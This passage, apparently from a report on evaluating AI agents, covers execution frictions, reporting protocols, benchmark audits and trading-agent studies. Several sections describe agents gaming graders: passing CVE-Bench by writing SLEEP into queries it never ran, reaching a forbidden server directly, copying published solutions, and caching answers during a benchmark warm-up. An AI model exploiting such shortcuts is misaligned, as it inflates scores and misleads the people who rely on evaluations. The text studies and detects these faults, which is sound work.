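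The buyer's figure also depends on a description of the deployment. A security company that wants to test its clients' networks with GPT-6.2 Astra needs to know how the version it can access performs with safeguards in place. The 12 successes in Zero Energy don't show this, though they are very relevant to a company worried about being attacked.

Forecasting an agent's performance in use requires considering both the model's ability and the obstacles that limit the agent in practice. Suppose an agent would complete 80% of its tasks without those obstacles but completes only 50% in use. Slow servers and missing connections to other software cause 20 points of the gap, and lasting obstacles cause the other 10. Better servers and connections would raise performance in use to 70% without any improvement in the model. The frictionless score would stay at 80%, so a forecaster who tracked only that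 score would miss the rise. Projecting today's 50% forward would underestimate the agent's future performance.

Cyberattacks show how quickly the relation between what AI models can do and how much attackers use them can change. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates after warnings about AI, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A forecast based on the models' test results would have predicted the rise too early, but it would also have been wrong to conclude from the lack of a comparable rise in September that the danger was small.

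The NCSC attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to widely available hacking software, used with cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI services. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, whereas the Astra models in Zero Energy had done original security research. The rise in attacks therefore doesn't measure the Astra models' shortfall, and it may be due more to cheaper access than to better models. A forecaster would need to track both the price of access and the models' ability.

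## A protocol for testing and reporting execution assumptions

A safety evaluator, a buyer and a forecaster need different numbers, so a protocol for testing an agent should begin by stating what the score is for. Several of the six steps below come from published proposals, most of them for trading agents. The rest combine ideas from finance and agent research. No study has yet tested the six steps together.

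| Step | Origin |
|---|---|
| 1. State the use that the score should describe | Published |
| 2. List the assumptions about information, delay, success of actions and cost | Synthesis of several published lists |
| 3. Date every source the agent can reach | Published for trading, extended here to other agents |
| 4. Run the same tasks without friction and at two or more stated levels of friction | Published for trading; the minimum of two levels is synthesis |
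| 5. Log every trial | Published |
| 6. Report the scores with and without friction, their difference, the stability of the ranking and a correction for selection | Each measure is published; the combination is synthesis |

### How each step works

Xu and colleagues recommend that researchers decide on their claim before the final test, including the main score, the comparison and any tuning they will allow. For the airline agent, the stated use might be handling rebooking requests from one airline's customers while they wait on the line.

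In the second step, the evaluator turns that statement into a list of conditions. For example, other customers may book seats while the model computes, a payment may time out after the charge goes through, and tokens cost money. The evaluator notes whether the test includes each condition, because readers can't otherwise tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) similarly requires a declaration of the conditions a test covers, along with exact software versions and full logs.

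The third step is to apply point-in-time dating to everything the agent can access. Xu and colleagues include the agent's own memory, since a summary written after a trade can carry later information into an earlier decision. The choice of tasks can also leak information. The stock pool for FinCon, a trading agent, was limited to stocks with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined, so a stock's eligibility depended partly on news from the test period.

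Xue's ranking experiment, which used six execution settings, is a precedent for the fourth step. The agent has to run again at each level of friction, because correcting the results afterward would miss the changes in its decisions. With only one level, readers couldn't tell whether slightly worse conditions would lower the agent's score by one point or 20.

The team has to define what counts as a trial before logging any. Xu and colleagues give the example of four prompts and three memory settings, which make 12 configurations. Running each five times produces 60 results. The team chooses among 12 candidates if it picks the configuration with the best average, but among 60 if it picks the best single run. The log should also include abandoned candidates, changes made after seeing results, and decisions to stop. It has to begin with the first experiment, because nobody can reconstruct unrecorded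 experiments later.

In the final step, a rank correlation alone can make a ranking look more stable than it is. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (Xue, 2026) ranked five models under ideal and stressed execution, and the two rankings were identical in five of six comparisons. But when Xue resampled the ten random seeds behind the results, the rankings matched exactly in only 26% to 76% of the draws. For the selection correction, a team can rerun the winner or apply the expected-maximum formula.

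### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues divide their Agentic Benchmark Checklist into task validity, outcome validity and reporting. The task validity checks cover the tools and environment, including whether anything remains from an earlier task and whether the agent can access the answers. The outcome validity checks are separate for each grading method, and the reporting checks cover statistical significance and known flaws, among other things. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and none met every reporting criterion.

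Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack web applications through known weaknesses. In one type of attack, the agent sends a database a command to pause if a guess about its contents is true, then measures the delay. The grader only checked whether the pause command, SLEEP, appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by writing it anywhere in a query, even if it never ran. This flaw raised measured performance by 32.5%.

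Another attack required tricking the application into contacting a forbidden server, but the agent could contact that server directly. Closing this shortcut lowered success rates by 10%. Overall, the repairs cut the overestimate by 33 percentage points (33% "in absolute terms"). The two separate effects add up to more than that, perhaps because some attempts benefited from both faults.

The checklist makes a test accurate under its own conditions, but it doesn't cover what happens when those conditions change. Some of its advice also conflicts with a friction test. Zhu and colleagues recommend stopping the evaluation when an outside service fails, which is sensible for the frictionless run, but a test of recovery has to continue so that the evaluator can see what the agent does next.

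Changes to live websites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section of OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, and lowered one agent's score there by 28 points. This strongly supports the advice to freeze the environment, so an evaluator should freeze the websites and add measured frictions to the frozen copy.

### Did the agent need the ability?

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, use the term protocol validity for the requirement that an agent must need the intended ability to earn its score. Their audit, HackDetect, examines the task's rules, the record of the run, the submitted work and the grader's output. A language model judges whether the test exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. Software then checks that the evidence the model cites exists. If the same task also has a score without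 the shortcut, the auditor calculates:

mislead gap = score with the shortcut − score without it

Following all three links prevents false accusations. An agent that opens a hidden answer file but doesn't use it has not inflated its score. A grader can also give full marks to an empty submission when the agent has not tried to cheat. In one timing benchmark, the warm-up used the same inputs as the measured run. The agent saved its answers during the warm-up, so the benchmark timed a lookup of about 0.009 milliseconds instead of the calculation.

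Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. They found such problems in 67.0% of the Frontier Science runs, 66.7% of the AutoLab runs and at most 21.7% of the runs from any other benchmark. The Frontier Science figure covers only the 494 passing runs out of 960, and most of the problems were solutions copied from published papers. For five of the other benchmarks, they had selected suspicious runs beforehand, so those rates don't show how common the problem is.

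The five cases with a comparison score had gaps of 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These cases had known shortcuts, so the gaps are not typical corrections for a benchmark. Of 53 Frontier Science runs, 38 had copied a source according to human labels. The judge caught 29 of these, missed nine, and wrongly flagged two other runs.

The mislead gap has the same form as implementation shortfall, but the audit covers different faults. The audit can catch an agent that reads tomorrow's fare. It would not normally flag a clock that pauses for every agent, because the agent takes no shortcut and the grader works as intended. An evaluator therefore needs the audit to find look-ahead and grading faults, and separate runs to test the effects of friction.

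### What trading studies report

Trading researchers have the most detailed reporting standards. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) proposes seven guidelines, covering the choice of assets, the order of training and test periods, the meaning of each action, execution and costs, leakage, code and logs, and systems with several agents. The guidelines are adapted to each study's purpose. For example, a study of a model that only rates the tone of news needs data in the right time order but may not need to account for trading costs.

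They also counted how many of 80 studies reported four basic items. The earlier group comes from a search up to March 9, 2026, and the later one from a search of the following months to September 30.

| Reported item | Earlier studies (19) | Later studies (61) | All 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-ordered data split | 2 | 48 | 62.5% |
| Trading costs | 1 | 46 | 58.8% |
| Choice of assets, including those that later disappear | 1 | 47 | 60.0% |
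| How orders execute | 11 | 36 | 58.8% |

The two searches used different databases, and the researchers checked the earlier group's coding more closely, so the large increases may partly reflect these differences. The share describing how orders execute rose only from 58% to 59%.

Xu and colleagues applied a stricter standard to 18 studies in their November 2026 review. To meet the standard for costs, for example, a study had to give figures for commission and at least one other friction in all applicable experiments. The counts exclude studies to which a question did not apply.

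| Subject | Fully reported | Partly reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of information and trades | 0 of 14 | 14 | 0 |
| What the model may remember | 0 of 16 | 5 | 11 |
| Choice of assets | 0 of 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Costs | 0 of 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Selection and repeated runs | 0 of 16 | 15 | 1 |
| Results in different market periods | 6 of 14 | 6 | 2 |

The last row is uncertain because the review gives the number of studies that met the standard as four in its text but six in its table. Xu and colleagues also chose their sample by hand to cover different designs, so the sample can't show how common these gaps are across the field. Still, the two reviews show how much a disclosure rate depends on the standard. Almost 59% of studies reported trading costs by Xia and colleagues' measure, while none of the 14 in the stricter review reported them fully.

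Reporting is also incomplete outside trading. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on their disclosure of five kinds of information. The eight agent benchmark papers averaged 0.38, and four papers on older benchmarks without agents averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models. One person did all the scoring, so another scorer might get somewhat different averages, but would probably agree that the cost figures were missing.

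*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes between attempted, technically completed, policy-compliant and externally verified outcomes. An airline agent may call the booking tool, change the database and follow the fare rules, but the customer has no valid ticket until the airline's system confirms the booking. A benchmark with a mock database can't test that last stage, and its report should state this limitation.

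### Can AI models find the faults?

Checking every task by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use AI models as auditors. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and flagged a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. This suggests that faults in those benchmarks lower scores more than they raise them, although removing hard tasks that the auditor had wrongly flagged would also raise scores.

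In a separate check on Terminal-Bench 2, an audit with the older Opus 4.6 found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers had fixed independently. The other 10 of its 24 reports did not clearly match any of those fixes, but some described real faults that the maintainers had not addressed. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes another automated auditor, BenchGuard, which found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's authors later confirmed. Both tools can find faults that people missed, but a person should check each report before removing a task.

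Xue's *Measurement Boundaries* shows why an auditor needs to be tested on more than whether it finds known faults. Two models audited records of agents' actions against four written rules. Xue made three versions of each of 100 cases, with zero, one or two planted violations, and told the models that any number of violations was possible.

| Result | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a violation where there was none | 98 of 100 cases | 45 of 100 |
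| Found both planted violations | 78 of 100 | 23 of 100 |
| Found both and reported nothing else | 21 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| Share of all reports that were correct | 15% | 20% |

DeepSeek found more of the planted violations, but it also raised a false alarm in almost every clean case, so counting only the violations it found makes it look like a better auditor than it is. Adding a second violation made the first harder to find. Detection of the first fell in five of the six combinations of auditor and data source, with a median drop of 27 percentage points, and three of the drops were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

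In an earlier set of two-violation cases, naming the specific rule to check raised detection from 30% to 83% for DeepSeek and from 32% to 93% for GLM-5. The list of assumptions from the second step could therefore work well as instructions for an auditor. However, Xue did not measure false alarms under these instructions and tested only two models and one pairing of violations. The original answer key also listed only one violation in cases that had two, so scoring against it penalized auditors for a correct report.

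### From 80% to a reported range

In this invented example, a developer advertises an airline agent that completes 80% of 500 rebooking tasks. The log shows that this was the best result from ten prompts, each run once. Five fresh runs of the winning prompt average 78%, so about 2 points were probably luck. The list of dated sources shows that web search could return pages from after the as-of date. With those pages hidden, the average falls to 74%.

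The evaluator then uses the airline's records to set two levels of friction. On an ordinary day, the last suitable seat sells after 25 minutes on average and one tool call in 100 fails. On a severe day, the seat sells after 12 minutes and one call in 50 fails. The agent may spend up to $1 per request at either level.

| Frictions in the test | Ordinary day | Severe day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 74% |
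| Live clock only | 68% | 63% |
| Failing tools only | 66% | 62% |
| Spending cap only | 71% | 71% |
| All three | 62% | 44% |

On an ordinary day, the frictions lower the score by 6, 8 and 3 points when applied separately, which adds up to 17. When applied together, they lower it by only 12 points because some tasks fail under more than one of them.

The evaluator can also start with all three frictions and remove one at a time. Pausing the clock raises the score from 62% to 64%, making the tools reliable raises it to 65%, and lifting the spending cap raises it to 64%. These gains add up to only 7 points because a task blocked by more than one friction still fails when only one is removed. Adding up the individual effects therefore gives 17 points or 7, depending on the method, while the three frictions together lower the score by 12.

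On a severe day, the separate losses add up to 26 points, but the combined loss is 30. Retrying a failed call takes time and money, so a retry that saves the booking when the clock is paused may come too late when it is running, or may use up the budget.

The evaluator would report scores of 74% without friction, 62% on an ordinary day and 44% on a severe one, alongside the advertised 80%. Each score has a margin of about 4 points either way because the number of tasks is limited. The expected range in use is 44% to 62%, or roughly 40% to 66% with the margins, provided the ordinary and severe friction levels cover the conditions the airline will face.

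Suppose a second, faster agent scores 66%, 61% and 52% on the same three tests. The first agent scores 8 points higher without friction, about the same on an ordinary day, and 8 points lower on a severe one. If one request in ten comes on a severe day, both agents would complete about 60% of requests overall, and the airline could reasonably choose the cheaper one.

### Who chooses the friction?

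The airline could set these levels from its records of sales and failures. A developer without such records has to guess, and has an interest in choosing levels that favor its own agent. The first agent's developer would prefer mild friction, while the rival's would prefer a severe test. A benchmark's maintainers could set common levels for every entry, though no single level suits every buyer. They could also publish scores over a range of levels, so that buyers can find the level closest to their own conditions and see where the ranking changes.

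Developers can tune a stress test to make an agent look better, just as they can tune a prompt. Five clock speeds, four failure rates and three spending caps make 60 possible tests. A developer that runs them all and publishes only the most favourable result is reporting the best of 60, even if the agent never changed. The log of trials should include every test run, and the evaluator should publish the chosen settings before the first scored run.

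Such a commitment needs a timestamp from a third party to prove when the plan existed. Xue published digital fingerprints of the audit study's plan, tasks and results, which let readers check that the files belong together. But Xue acknowledges that the fingerprints don't prove the plan came first, since the author could have changed all the files.

An agent that rarely acts can also appear robust. In Xue's trading test, DeepSeek V4 Pro made no trades in 358 of 360 replayed runs, so stressed execution had almost no trades to affect. The evaluator should therefore report how often each agent acts and include a do-nothing agent, like the one tested on tau-bench, for comparison.

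### Paying for the extra runs

Testing every combination of the three frictions on an ordinary day takes eight sets of runs, and the severe-day results take another four. With five runs of 500 tasks in each set, that is 30,000 attempts. If an attempt costs 50 cents, the full test costs $15,000, compared with $250 for the single run behind a headline score. Testing only the frictionless condition and the two combined levels would cost $3,750. That smaller test would give a buyer the range of scores but wouldn't show which friction causes the losses.

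Running an entire agent benchmark can already cost thousands of dollars per model, according to Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, who suspect that this is why some researchers test on only part of a benchmark without saying so. Evaluators can reasonably save money by using fewer tasks if they draw them at random and report how many they used. The single-friction runs are the best place to save, since they help explain the range but don't determine it.

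Replaying stored answers costs even less because it needs no new model calls. Xue recorded each model's answers under ideal and stressed execution, then replayed both sets under both conditions. In these replays, stressed execution lowered the return by an average of 1.7 percentage points, about a tenth of the return under ideal execution. Separate runs under the two conditions differed by 1.35 points, but only 19.8% of the pairs made the same decisions, all of them from the nearly inactive model. A replay doesn't show how the agent would respond to frictions, but it can help an evaluator decide which ones to test with a full rerun.

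### Checking the range against real use

Even a careful protocol may leave out the friction that matters most. The best check is to publish a prediction of the agent's performance, deploy the agent, and compare the prediction with the results on the same kinds of tasks. In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did something similar by comparing paper trading with a backtest for 14 trading methods. The paper trading used live prices and simulated money on a cryptocurrency exchange, and the backtest used the same settings, fees and dates, from June to September 2026.

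Ten of the 14 methods earned more in paper trading than in the backtest. The average gap in either direction was 6.25 percentage points, and one agent using a Qwen model returned 37.8% in paper trading compared with 11.4% in the backtest. The gap had almost no correlation with a method's delay (0.05) or its slippage, the difference between intended and actual prices (−0.15). A protocol that only subtracted a penalty for delay and slippage would have predicted these gaps badly. Some of the gap for language-model agents may also come from random variation in their answers, so an evaluator needs repeated runs to know how large a gap to expect by chance.

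Yu and colleagues then traded four of the methods with real money for four weeks. Three earned less than in paper trading over the same dates, but two of the four earned more than in the backtest. Paper trading was closer than the backtest to the real returns, but by only about 9% on average. Four methods over four weeks are too small a sample to show how accurate such tests usually are.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* provides a larger record of deployed agents. It covers 7.5 million model calls over 21 days in one group of trading agents. It also covers a second group, which lost money between June and August 2026. Because users wrote their own strategies, an evaluator would have to test the same agents with the same user settings beforehand to use such a record.

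For the airline agent, the equivalent of paper trading is a shadow test, in which the agent receives real requests and proposes actions, but staff carry out the bookings. The test shows whether real requests are harder than the benchmark's and how often seats sell while the model computes. It can't show how the agent handles a failed payment, so the airline would next let the agent complete a few bookings under supervision.

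A result between 44% and 62% would only weakly support the protocol, because the range is wide and two errors can cancel out. The airline should therefore also compare each friction in the test with its own records. For example, if the agent completes 60% of requests but payments fail four times as often as the test assumed, some other part of the test was probably too harsh.
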